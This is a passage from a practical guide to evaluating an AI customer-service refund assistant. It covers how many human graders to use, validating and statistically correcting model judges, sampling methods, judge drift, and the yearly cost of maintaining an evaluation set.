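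For most products, a sensible compromise is to have one expert decide and a second check a sample. The shop's second grading is a check of this kind and costs $500. Several regular graders make more sense when mistakes are dangerous, when the product covers more than one specialty, or when users reasonably want different things. In the last case, with a single verdict, the company would miss a disagreement it needs to know about.

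### More cases or more graders per case?

A fixed budget can pay for many cases with one grade each, or for fewer cases with several. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with a simulation fitted to five sets of human labels, on subjects such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. They simulated one model that answered just as the human graders did and another whose answers contained 30% random noise, then looked for the smallest budget at which they could reliably tell the two apart. They tested budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 graders per case.

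The best choice depended on whether the measure compared each model with the majority verdict or with the full spread of human opinion.

| Labels | Majority verdict: total ratings (graders per item) | Spread of opinion: total ratings (graders per item) |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensive content across cultures | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
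| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

One or two graders per item were best for measuring the majority verdict in four of the five sets, but measuring the spread of opinion took at least 40 per item. Summarising these results in *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), Korn and Welty say that a test needs more than ten graders per item to reflect the range of human opinion, and that the usual three to five are often not enough.

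There are three reasons not to copy these numbers directly. At 240 graders per item, 250 ratings would cover only one item. The study's graders labelled tweets and comments, whereas the shop's experts grade the assistant's replies. The researchers also did not collect new data to check their results.

The simulation also treated every rating as if it came from a new person. In practice, the same people grade many items, and adding items can't average out the leniency of one person who grades them all. A follow-up paper, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), accounted for this. For toxic comments, the number of ratings needed to compare models on the majority verdict rose from 500 to 2,500. For the chatbot conversations, 40 graders per item now worked best even for the majority verdict.

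Translation ratings are closer to the shop's situation because people rate a system's output. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rankings of translation systems were consistently more stable when each document got one rating than when half as many documents got two each.

The shop's own figures mostly support this. Suppose it has $2,000, enough for 400 grades, to estimate the pass rate from real conversations. The standard error is 2.0 points if it grades 400 conversations once each, and 2.4 points if it gets two grades each for 200 conversations and the graders agree at the experts' level of 0.48.

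Written cases are different because each costs $15 before anyone grades it. For $5,000, the shop can write 250 cases and grade each once, or write 200 and grade each twice. Grading twice is slightly better, with a standard error of 2.4 points instead of 2.5. That advantage disappears once the shop runs the set a second time, because it pays for the writing once but for the grading on every run.

The shop should therefore spend most of its grading money on new conversations with one grade each, and have the second expert grade only a sample. Cases that will serve as a reference for a long time, such as the examples used to test a model judge, should all get a second grade, because a wrong verdict there does more damage and a second opinion costs only $5.

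## How much human grading can a model judge replace?

A model judge can do most of the grading, but it saves less of the expert's time than you might expect from its low price. If the expert grades 200 of the refund assistant's conversations and a judge grades 5,000, the shop learns the pass rate about as precisely as if the expert had graded 333 without a judge. This assumes the judge wrongly fails 5% of good conversations and wrongly passes 25% of bad ones.

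### What a label costs

Three studies give prices for short labelling tasks. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 2026) had crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, 2026) had people and a model mark opinions in sentences from restaurant reviews. Hartmann (*Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, 2026) asked people and models which of three meanings "they" had in Reddit comments.

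| Task | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok comment (Hakimi and colleagues) | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| Review sentence (Donhauser and colleagues) | £0.41 for three crowdworkers | $0.0025 on the team's own hardware; $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro |
| Meaning of "they" (Hartmann) | $0.41, or $0.93 per usable label | No figure given |
| Refund conversation (assumption) | $5 | Depends on the model |

A frontier model can cost nearly as much as crowd labour. Since £0.41 is about $0.55, GPT-5.2 Pro would cost two-thirds as much as three crowdworkers and about twice as much as one. Human labels can also cost more than they first appear to. Hartmann discarded the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers, which more than doubled the price of a usable label.

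These tasks are much shorter than grading a conversation. The typical TikTok comment had 14 words, while the shop's expert needs five minutes for each conversation and costs 60 times as much per label. The model's price also rises with length. Donhauser and colleagues allowed 10,000 tokens (the word fragments providers charge for) per sentence, mostly for instructions and examples. If a refund conversation needed the same number, using a model to judge all 20,000 conversations a month would cost between $50 and $7,200, compared with $100,000 for the expert. The shop can afford the lower end of that range, if it can trust the model's verdicts.

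In the TikTok study, Hakimi and colleagues found that small classifiers trained on a large number of cheap labels from GPT-5.2 beat those trained on human labels. But they still needed human labels to compare the classifiers, and collected several for each comment in the test set.

### Validating a judge

A team validates a judge by comparing its verdicts with an expert's on outputs that weren't used to write the judge's prompt. A judge needs at least 100 labelled examples, according to hamel.dev's *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025). *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* suggests using 75% of the labels to improve the prompt and holding out the rest.

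The shop already has 100 graded conversations from its error analysis, and the engineer can use those to write the judge's prompt. The judge should receive the order record and the policy text along with the conversation. In Hartmann's study, GPT-5 was right 94% of the time when it did not look up the surrounding discussion and 84% when it did. Some of that gap may come from harder items, but there is little reason to make the judge search for facts the shop can supply.

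The expert then grades 100 new random conversations for the held-out part, at a cost of $500, or $1,000 with a second expert's grades. These are assumed results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Expert fails | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the expert on 91 conversations, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 80 and never find a failure, so the team should calculate accuracy separately for good and bad outputs. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, here 76/80 or 0.95. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that it fails, here 15/20 or 0.75.

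The judge's TNR of 0.75 is better than the second expert's result in the first round of grading, when the second expert failed only 10 of the 20 conversations that the first expert had failed. Yan, who wrote *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, argues that human performance is the right benchmark, and has seen people miss as many as half the defects after reading hundreds of samples. Some of the judge's nine apparent errors may therefore be the expert's. The expert should reread those conversations, preferably without knowing which verdict was the judge's. This won't reveal mistakes that the expert and the judge share, which is one reason to pay for a second expert's grading.

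The larger problem is that 20 failures are too few to measure the TNR precisely. Its standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/20), or about 10 points, and the 95% Wilson interval runs from 53% to 89%. With 100 failures, the standard error would fall to about 4 points. Yan recommends collecting 50 to 100 failures, but a 75/25 split leaves only 13 to 25 of them in the held-out part, which is enough to reject a bad judge but not to measure how good an acceptable one is.

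At the assistant's 80% pass rate, the expert would have to read 500 random conversations to find 100 failures, which would cost $2,500. Yan suggests using a reasonably precise judge to find likely failures for people to label. This works well for collecting examples to improve the prompt, but not for measuring the TNR. If the expert read only conversations the judge had marked as failures, the sample would include none of the failures it missed, and its measured TNR would be 100%.

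Descript, whose agent helps users edit videos, moved from manual grading to model judges. Anthropic reports that Descript's evaluations check whether the agent avoids breaking anything, does what the user asked, and does it well. The product team defines the criteria, and people periodically check the judges' calibration. Descript now regularly runs separate sets for quality and regressions. The example shows that the move is practical, but not how much grading it replaced, because Anthropic gives no figures for the judges' accuracy or the hours saved.

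### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A judge's raw pass rate mixes correct passes with bad outputs that it let through:

observed rate = TPR × true rate + (1 − TNR) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + TNR − 1)/(TPR + TNR − 1)

For the refund assistant, an observed 81% becomes (0.81 + 0.75 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.75 − 1), or 80%.

The raw figure is only one point too high because the two kinds of error nearly cancel at this pass rate. If the true rate were 60%, the raw figure would be 67%, and at a true rate of 95% it would be 91.5%. An uncorrected judge therefore makes a poor product look better than it is and a very good one look worse.

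The judge's errors also shrink measured improvements, just as an expert's do. Here a true gain of 5 points appears as 3.5, or 5 × (TPR + TNR − 1), so the shop needs about twice as many cases to detect it as it would with perfect grades.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978 and also applies to medical screening tests. They tried it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two models' answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias in the estimated win rates of all six models they tested. The 95% intervals were reliable but wide, spanning 18 to 27 points.

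The intervals are wide because they include uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. An observed rate of 81% would mean a true rate of 77% if the refund judge's TNR were 0.65, and 82.5% if it were 0.85. Grading more conversations with the judge doesn't reduce this uncertainty.

A team that has human grades can also ignore the judge and average those grades. The average of 200 random expert grades has a standard error of 2.8 points. Using the same grades to correct the judge's verdicts on 5,000 conversations gives a slightly larger standard error of 2.9 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs must get at least 85% of each right before the corrected figure can beat human grades alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval,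 an easier benchmark.

The correction is more useful for comparing versions of the product. The shop can validate the judge once and then run it on every new prompt. If the observed gain is 3.5 points, an error of 10 points in the TNR changes the corrected gain only from 5 points to 4.4 or 5.8. This works only if the judge makes each kind of error equally often on both versions.

### Prediction-powered inference

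A more precise way to combine the two kinds of grade is prediction-powered inference. The judge grades a large random sample, and the expert grades a small one that the judge has also graded. The team takes the judge's average on the large sample and adds the average difference between the expert's and the judge's grades on the small one:

estimate = judge's average + average of (human grade − judge's grade)

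Suppose the judge passes 81% of 5,000 live conversations. On 200 conversations that both grade, the expert passes 160 and the judge passes 162, so the expert's pass rate is 1 point lower. Subtracting that point from the judge's 81% gives an estimate of 80%.

The precision comes from the judge being right most of the time. Expert grades vary a lot from one conversation to the next, with a variance of 0.16 at an 80% pass rate. The differences between the expert and the judge are mostly zero, and their variance is only 0.09. The variance of the estimate is:

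0.154/5,000 + 0.090/200 = 0.00048

The first term is the uncertainty in the judge's average and the second is the uncertainty in the difference. The expert alone would need 0.16/0.00048, or about 333 grades, to reach the same precision. Even with unlimited judge grades, this number would rise only to 356, because the second term depends on the expert's 200 grades. A refinement called power tuning reduces the weight of the judge's grades according to how well they track the expert's. With a weight of about 0.7, the estimate in this example is as precise as one from about 390 expert grades.

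#### How many grades to buy from each

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to divide a budget between a cheap grader, here the model judge, and an expensive one, here the human expert. The best share for the expert depends on the two graders' prices, the judge's error rate and the variance of the expert's grades. The table applies the paper's formula, without power tuning, to the refund assistant. Every row gives the same precision, and the table assumes the judge is equally accurate at both judge prices.

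| Price of a judge's grade | Expert grades | Judge grades | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 200 | 0 | $1,000 |
| $0.0025 | 115 | 4,525 | $585 |
| $0.36 | 139 | 457 | $860 |

The cheaper judge saves $415 per measurement, about what four hours of the engineer's time costs. A judge is hardly worth building for a company that measures its pass rate only once. It is much more worthwhile if the engineer tests new prompts every week, because the judge can grade every trial within minutes while the expert checks a sample.

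By the same formula, the simple method gains nothing from a pass/fail judge whose error rate exceeds the variance of the expert's grades. At a pass rate of 80%, that limit is 16%, and the refund judge is wrong only 9% of the time. If the assistant improved to a 95% pass rate, the same judge would be wrong 6% of the time, which is above the new limit of 4.75%. Power tuning would still help somewhat, but a judge that was good enough for an early version may need to improve as the product does.

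In their own tests, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena questions. Their best method reached a typical error of 5 points with about 40% of the usual budget, or about 50% on a subset of especially easy and especially hard questions. However, the expensive grader in both tests was another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to imitate it. A judge may well predict a human expert's grades less accurately. The method also helped on a question-answering dataset with human labels.

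#### When the two samples differ

Prediction-powered inference, in this simple form, needs the expert's sample to resemble the conversations the shop wants to measure. Suppose the shop reuses a validation sample that it deliberately filled with failures, with 100 good conversations and 100 bad ones. The judge wrongly fails 5 of the good ones and wrongly passes 25 of the bad ones, so the average difference is −10 points. Adding this to the judge's 81% gives 71%, which is nine points too low.

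The correction based on TPR and TNR still gives 80%, because it treats good and bad outputs separately. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. The shop should therefore use prediction-powered inference when it has a fresh random sample from live traffic, and the TPR and TNR correction when the sample has extra failures.

### Choosing which outputs people should grade

A random sample is the simplest choice, and it works with both methods. But because expert grades are expensive, researchers have looked for better ways to sample.

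Lee and colleagues use a small pilot to calculate the best mix of good and bad outputs for the TPR and TNR correction. About a third of the refund judge's validation sample should be failures. With 200 labels, this mix lowers the standard error from 2.9 points to about 2.7. The gain doesn't justify reading hundreds of extra conversations, but the mix makes sense if the shop already has failures it found without the judge's help.

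Another option is to send the expert more of the conversations that the judge is most likely to get wrong. To keep the result unbiased, each difference between their grades counts in inverse proportion to the conversation's chance of selection. If the expert reads half of the doubtful conversations and 2% of the rest, a difference counts twice in the first group and 50 times in the second. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that this helped most when some questions were clearly harder to judge than others. On their more uniform datasets, it was little better than random selection, partly because the models' estimates of their own uncertainty were poor.

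Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Metric Match*, address a slightly different problem, which is how to estimate a judge's agreement with people from very few human grades. Their method uses other language models as temporary substitutes for people:

1. The judge and several other models score every output.
2. The team calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models overall.
3. A program draws 20 random subsets of the size that people can afford to grade.
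4. People grade the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the overall figure.

The method assumes that a subset that is typical for other models will probably be typical for people too. Across 15 sets of human scores and five judges, it reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with random selection, and people needed to grade 32.5% fewer outputs for the same accuracy. In a medical example, 25 grades gave the same accuracy as 50. At five minutes per grade and $500 an hour, needing 25 fewer grades saved $1,041.67.

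Metric Match's average advantage over random selection is unreliable in any single trial. It beat random selection in only 53.8% of trials, and in about half of them when there were 50 human grades. Unell and colleagues also tested it mainly on rating scales and correlation measures. At the shop's prices, 25 fewer grades would save $125, so the shop might as well choose at random. A hospital that can afford only ten specialist grades has more to gain from Metric Match.

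### Judge bias

All these corrections assume that the judge's errors on the validation sample resemble its errors on the outputs the team wants to grade. A change to the product can break this assumption. Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant's replies longer and more polite but no more correct. If this leads the judge to pass more incorrect replies, its TNR might fall from 0.75 to 0.65. The true pass rate is still 80%, but the judge now passes 83% of replies. Correcting with the old TNR gives 82.9%, so the shop would see a gain of about 3 points even though the true pass rate hadn't changed.

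*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one validation sample for several models without justification. It also advises teams to report any difference in the judge's accuracy between the models, with a confidence interval. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can make the worse one score higher.

Checking for a difference is expensive because the shop would need about 330 failures from each version to reliably detect a fall in the TNR from 0.75 to 0.65. It's more practical to have the expert grade a random sample of both versions' outputs whenever the decision matters and the judge's grades show only a small gain. If the expert's grades don't support the gain, the engineer shouldn't count on it.

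The wording of the judge's prompt can affect the measured result as much as the product does. In the TikTok study, GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of comments hostile when it answered a single overall question, but 21.8% when the prompt asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. The advantage of model labels over human ones also depended on the two-question version. Even with both questions, Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, labelled 30.6% hostile because it flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. A judge can be accurate on average and still be wrong about one subject, so the shop should check its judge's errors separately for late returns, damaged items and bundles.

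Having the judge grade the same item several times won't remove this kind of bias. Donhauser and colleagues ran one model five times on each sentence, and its answers agreed with each other far more than the crowdworkers' did. But systems trained on its labels did no better overall than those trained on students' labels, and experts' labels usually gave the best results.

Some biases, such as a preference for whichever output comes first, appear only when a judge compares two outputs. Yan runs each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and records a tie if the verdict changes. The shop's judge doesn't have this problem because it grades one conversation at a time.

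Hartmann's study shows that a team can miss flaws in its instructions if it replaces human graders with a model, even one that is more accurate than most people. The best model, Kimi K3, labelled 94.5% of the items correctly, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of 48 people. One person scored 95.7% on a smaller part of the dataset. But many people disagreed with an instruction to treat words such as "everyone" as plural, because it conflicted with the general definition they had read. Their answers were counted as errors, but they led Hartmann to revise the categories. The models tended to apply the instruction as written. If the shop's rubric wrongly counted the 30 days from the order date, a model judge might apply that rule thousands of times, whereas an experienced support worker would be more likely to question it.

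### Where code makes both unnecessary

When a case includes the correct refund, code can compare that refund with the shop's records, so neither a model judge nor a person needs to grade the case. This covers 16 of the 20 failures in the invented error analysis. The Information's *How Companies Are Using Old-School Software to Grade AI Agents* describes businesses using the same approach.

Replacing a judge with a reliable code check also removes one source of the errors that build up when a team combines several judges. Suppose the shop used separate judges for the refund, the reason given, the offer of store credit and the tone, and a reply had to satisfy all four. If each judge passed 95% of good replies and their errors were independent, only 81% of good replies would pass.

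A code check can still test for the wrong thing. Anthropic describes tasks from the evaluation organisation METR whose instructions were to reach a certain score, while the grading code required models to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions lost marks. Unlike a judge's error, this kind of mistake happens the same way every time, and an engineer can fix it permanently once someone has read the failed trials.

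Live conversations are harder to check with code because nobody has stored the right answer. Code can still find refunds issued after day 30 and, if the assistant records its promises, refunds that were promised but never paid. It can't tell whether the customer asked for a refund on one item or the whole order, so the shop still needs a judge or the expert to check a sample of these conversations.

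That leaves the four conversations in which the assistant correctly refused a late return but didn't mention store credit. The first step is to tell the assistant to mention it. If the problem continues and the shop needs a judge for it, finding 50 examples would require reading about 1,250 random conversations, which would cost $6,250. A database query can narrow the search to unrefunded parcels delivered 31 to 60 days earlier, where all of these failures occur. Because the query doesn't use the judge's verdicts, it also avoids the selection problem that inflates the TNR.

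The shop could remove the need for this judge by changing the product. If the assistant had to offer store credit through a tool that recorded the offer and showed it to the customer, code could check the offer too. The expert would then have more time for tone and unusual requests, which a database doesn't record.

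## What does it take to keep the set and the human grading running?

Under the same assumptions, keeping the evaluation set useful costs the shop about $18,950 a year, more than twice the $8,000 it cost to build. More than half of the yearly cost goes to paying the expert to read new conversations. If the shop stopped paying, the set would still produce a pass rate after every change, but that rate would become a less and less accurate measure of how the assistant treats customers.

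### How a set loses its value

Customers' requests are the first thing to change. If the shop builds its set in summer, it will contain no conversations about Christmas gifts. In December, gift returns might grow to 10% of conversations, many from people with no order number, and the assistant might handle only half of them correctly. If it still gets 80% of everything else right, its true pass rate falls to 77%, which means 600 more wrong answers a month, but its pass rate on the set will still be 80%.

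A new refund policy damages the set more directly, because it can make a case's expected answer wrong. If the shop extends the refund window from 30 days to 45, the customer who asks on day 40 is owed a refund, and the case that requires a refusal is wrong. If the tests load the current policy, a correct assistant will fail this case, and an engineer may spend an afternoon trying to fix the failure. If the case stores the old policy text, the assistant will keep passing, even though the rule being tested no longer applies.

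A set can also become too easy. Once the product passes nearly everything, the set is saturated and no longer shows improvement. Anthropic reports that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests missed the model's gains on longer, more complex tasks. Qodo then built a new set of agent tasks, which showed the progress much more clearly.

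The refund assistant would reach the same point if it passed 196 of its 200 cases. Even a version that fixed the last four failures and broke nothing would only bring the p-value down to 0.125. *AI Evals* suggests that a set with a 70% pass rate may be more useful than one with a 100% pass rate.

#### Faulty and leaked cases

Some low scores come from faults in the test. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after repairs to the benchmark and a change to the program that ran the model, so the rise doesn't show how much each contributed. A product team that repairs its cases should rerun the old version of the product on them before changing anything else.

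SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, shows how many faults can remain after careful checking. OpenAI created it in 2024 from 1,699 older problems, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each one. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, which looked like saturation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two other problems with the set.

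The first was faulty cases. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and 59.4% of these had serious faults. Some tests required a specific function name that wasn't in the problem description, and others checked for repairs beyond those described. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%.

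The second was leakage. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and advised other developers to do the same.

A shop's private cases are much less exposed, but they can leak if an engineer copies them into the assistant's prompt as examples. The audit looked only at problems that a model often failed, so it would have missed most tests that accept wrong answers. The shop's expert should therefore read some passing trials too.

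#### Rising standards

Companies expect more of a product as it improves. While Lu and colleagues were building AlphaEval, several partner companies raised their quality standards because the agents had got better, so the rubrics needed continual revision. Raising the standards was a business decision about what customers should get, unlike criteria drift within a grading session.

The shop might accept correct but curt replies in the first year and reject them in the second. If 5 of every 100 conversations would have passed under the old rule but fail under the new one, the pass rate drops from 80% to 75% even though the assistant hasn't changed. To separate the effect of the new rule from changes in the assistant, the expert can regrade an earlier batch of 100 under the new rubric. A stricter rule can't turn a failure into a pass, so the expert only needs to reread the 80 conversations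 that passed, which costs $400.

#### A new model behind the judge

Replacing a judge's underlying model can change the scores even if the prompt and the outputs being graded stay the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this on Brazilian exam essays. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 shifted the judge's severity by 45 points, and moving from 4.5 to 4.6 shifted it by 133 points in the opposite direction. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), an update from Mistral 3.1 to 3.2 put 93% of the scores on a single value, so they hardly distinguished one output from another.

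A newer judge isn't necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges on four datasets and found no robust gain between successive releases of the MiniMax models. Among Qwen3 models of increasing size, they found a robust gain only between the models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

Switching to a better judge can make the product look worse when it hasn't changed. The shop's current judge passes 95% of good conversations and fails 75% of bad ones. A replacement that passed 93% of the good ones and failed 90% of the bad ones would make fewer mistakes overall, but the raw pass rate would fall from 81% to 76%.

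*Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the product. In one test, the researchers imitated an unannounced update by having the same model grade the same answers under a harsher prompt. A team can run a similar check by having the new judge grade 200 stored conversations that the old judge has graded. Because the conversations haven't changed, any difference in the grades must come from the judge. This costs between $0.50 and $72 at the judge prices given earlier. The team can then compare both sets of grades with the expert's old verdicts to see which judge is more accurate.

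### A maintenance routine

Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 in each week between (*How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?*, hamel.dev, 2025). They also recommend a review after any major change or incident, or a sudden rise in complaints. A new product needs weekly analysis until its failures settle into a pattern, while a mature one may need it only monthly.

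For the refund assistant, a four-week review could go like this:

1. The engineer draws 100 random conversations from the past four weeks.
2. The expert grades them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and writes a note on each failure.
3. If the shop uses a judge, it grades the same conversations, and the engineer compares the verdicts.
4. The expert turns new kinds of failure into cases.
5. The engineer moves cases that the assistant now passes reliably into the regression set.
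6. The expert repairs or retires cases with wrong or ambiguous expected answers.
7. The engineer saves the result as a new version of the set and runs the current assistant on both the old and new versions.

For the weekly traces, Husain and Shankar suggest choosing outliers, such as very long conversations or ones where the customer had to try several times. These help find problems, but the shop should leave them out of its estimate of the pass rate.

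The review schedule is a rule of thumb, but the shop can check whether reviews are frequent enough. A new failure that affects 1% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in three reviews of 100 conversations each. With a review every four weeks, the failure could affect about 550 customers before the shop could be fairly sure of having seen it. Fortnightly reviews would halve that number, which may be worthwhile if each failure is expensive. A single review is too small to track the pass rate closely. Its standard error is 4 percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 76% between two reviews is no cause for alarm.

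Rechecking the judge takes longer too. Each review contains about 20 failures, so the shop needs about five reviews to collect the 100 that a precise check requires. Those expert grades remain useful if the shop later replaces the judge, because the new one can grade the same stored conversations. The engineer should keep some of the grades out of the judge's prompt so that they can be used for this check.

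#### Adding and retiring cases

Production failures are the best source of new cases because they reflect what customers now ask. AI Engineer's *Turning Agent Failures into Better Evals* (2025) summarizes a conference talk by two Zapier developers on how Zapier turns feedback on its agents into reproducible tests. It also warns that a narrow set can mislead a team choosing a model. In *Evals for Taste*, De Jonghe (2026) of Anthropic describes a set for a slide-making agent. The set began with real users' projects, and signs of user dissatisfaction later guided its development.

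The shop could reasonably require nine passes in a row, over three runs of the set, before moving a case to the regression set, because one pass doesn't show that the case is solved. An assistant with an 80% chance of passing each trial would pass all nine only 13% of the time.

Anthropic treats the regression set as a permanent safeguard, whereas *AI Evals* recommends retiring cases that always pass, or running them less often, especially if they need an expensive judge. A compromise suits the shop because running one case with three trials after each of 100 changes costs $15 a year, the same as writing a new case. The shop should keep a test for wrongly issued refunds even if the test always passes, but it doesn't need five near-identical tests of a day-25 return.

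#### Keeping scores comparable

Moving cases changes the pass rate. If the assistant passes 160 of the 200 cases and the engineer moves 100 of those passing cases to the regression set, the assistant passes 60 of the remaining 100. A manager who saw only the headline figure would think quality had fallen from 80% to 60%.

The shop should therefore store the versions of the cases, rubric and judge with every score, along with the assistant's prompt and model. Epoch AI publishes a similar record on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it labels the benchmark "Flawed", notes a major upgrade in February 2026 to the program that runs the models, and reports that it uses only 484 of the 500 problems.

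*AI Evals* accepts that scores from different versions of the set may not be comparable, and suggests tracking long-term progress through product measures such as the number of active users. That is sensible over several years, but over a few months the shop can learn more by running the same assistant on both versions, and the extra run costs only $30. If the assistant scores 80% on the old version and 72% on the new one, the new cases are harder. The engineer can also compare two versions of the assistant using only the cases that appear in both sets.

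### Owners and graders

Maintenance is easy to neglect when nobody is responsible for it. Most companies in the AlphaEval survey left testing to developers as a side task. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found it worked best to have dedicated evaluation teams handle the shared infrastructure while domain experts and product teams wrote most of the cases and ran the tests. It also encourages product managers, customer success managers and salespeople to contribute cases using a coding agent.

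A shop with one engineer and one expert can divide the work similarly. The engineer owns the test system and the version records, and the expert owns the rubric and the expected answers. Other support staff can suggest cases, but the expert should approve them. Otherwise, a colleague who likes to make exceptions for upset customers could add a case that contradicts the policy.

Grading 100 conversations takes the expert more than eight hours, and Anthropic says fatigue and changes of reviewer make manual review less reliable. To limit fatigue, the expert could spread the work over a week, at no more than two hours a day. Repeating ten conversations in each review to check the expert's consistency would add $50.

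The shop's second expert passes more conversations than the first, so a change of expert could make the product appear to improve when it hasn't. Before the current expert leaves, the successor should grade 100 old conversations without seeing the earlier verdicts, which costs $500, and then discuss the differences with the outgoing expert. Written reasons for past verdicts will help if the expert leaves suddenly.

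### The yearly budget

The table shows the routine's yearly cost. The hours, the number of runs and the price per trial are assumptions, like the shop's other figures.

| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four-week reviews | 13 reviews of 100 traces, at $5 each | $6,500 |
| Weekly reading | 39 weeks of 20 traces, at $5 each | $3,900 |
| Engineer's upkeep | 48 hours | $4,800 |
| Replacement cases | 50 cases, at $15 each | $750 |
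| Running the set | 100 runs of 200 cases, three trials each, at $0.05 a trial | $3,000 |
| Total | | $18,950 |

The expert spends about 173 hours a year reading, a little over three hours a week. The engineer spends 48 hours a year, or four a month, repairing tests when the order system changes, updating the code checks and keeping the records. This budget is for a set that relies mainly on code checks. *AI Evals* says that a model judge needs maintenance every week, and even one extra hour a week of the engineer's time for that would add $5,200 a year. The budget also leaves out time spent investigating failures after each run, because that work is part of improving the assistant.

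The total depends heavily on the reading schedule and even more on the expert's rate. The shop would spend $24,150 a year with fortnightly reviews and 20 traces in each of the other weeks, or $15,050 if the assistant were stable enough to need only the four-week reviews. If the expert charged $500 an hour, the original schedule would cost about $100,700, and the shop would have a strong reason to read fewer traces or give the easier ones to somebody cheaper.

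#### Products with long tasks

Running the set costs the shop little because each conversation is short. Longer tasks cost more. In AlphaEval, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 46 turns and 14 minutes per task, and Lu and colleagues tested only 14 of the 24 possible combinations of model and agent product, partly because of cost. At 14 minutes per trial, running 200 cases three times each would take 140 hours, or seven hours with 20 trials running at once.

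Long tasks also need more engineering. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Khan describes coding tasks that take from a couple of minutes to 40 minutes. Each needs its own isolated machine with the right code and everything else required to reproduce the fault. If part of that setup is missing, the agent may fail for reasons unrelated to its ability.

The next table shows the shop's routine applied to an invented product of this kind. The assumptions are that an expert needs half an hour to read a trace and an hour to write a case, that the engineer's hours double, and that each trial costs $2.

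| Work | Refund assistant | Product with long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 2,080 traces | $10,400 | $62,400 |
| Engineer's upkeep | $4,800 | $9,600 |
| 50 replacement cases | $750 | $3,000 |
| 60,000 trials | $3,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $18,950 | $195,000 |

Trials now make up more than 60% of the total, compared with 16% for the refund assistant. The team could save money by running the full set once a month instead of after every change, and using 40 cases with a single trial for the other 88 runs. Trials would then cost $21,440, and the whole budget would fall to $96,440. But the short runs would reliably detect only changes of about 14 points or more, so smaller regressions might go unnoticed until the monthly run.

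### Can AI agents maintain the set?

Some developers want AI agents to take over much of this work. In the talk *You should build evaluation engineers instead of evaluation sets*, Ryhl (2026), chief executive of the startup Parahelp, argues that current methods are insufficient for agents that spend hours on complex tasks. For the refund assistant, having an agent write the replacement cases would save at most $750 a year, or 4% of the budget. An agent would have to take over some of the reading or the engineering to save much more.

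The most encouraging evidence is that language models can help find faulty cases. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare each task's instructions with its reference solution, grading code and software environment. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific tasks that had passed several rounds of expert review, the method found 12 defects that the benchmark's authors confirmed. In one, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another.

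A second test measured how much the models missed. Experts had independently revised 17 of 50 biology tasks, correcting 24 problems. The best single model found 13 of these, and five models together found 20. All five also flagged a reference solution that dropped two samples, a step the instructions didn't mention and the experts had not marked. Checking the 50 tasks with all five models cost $14.38.

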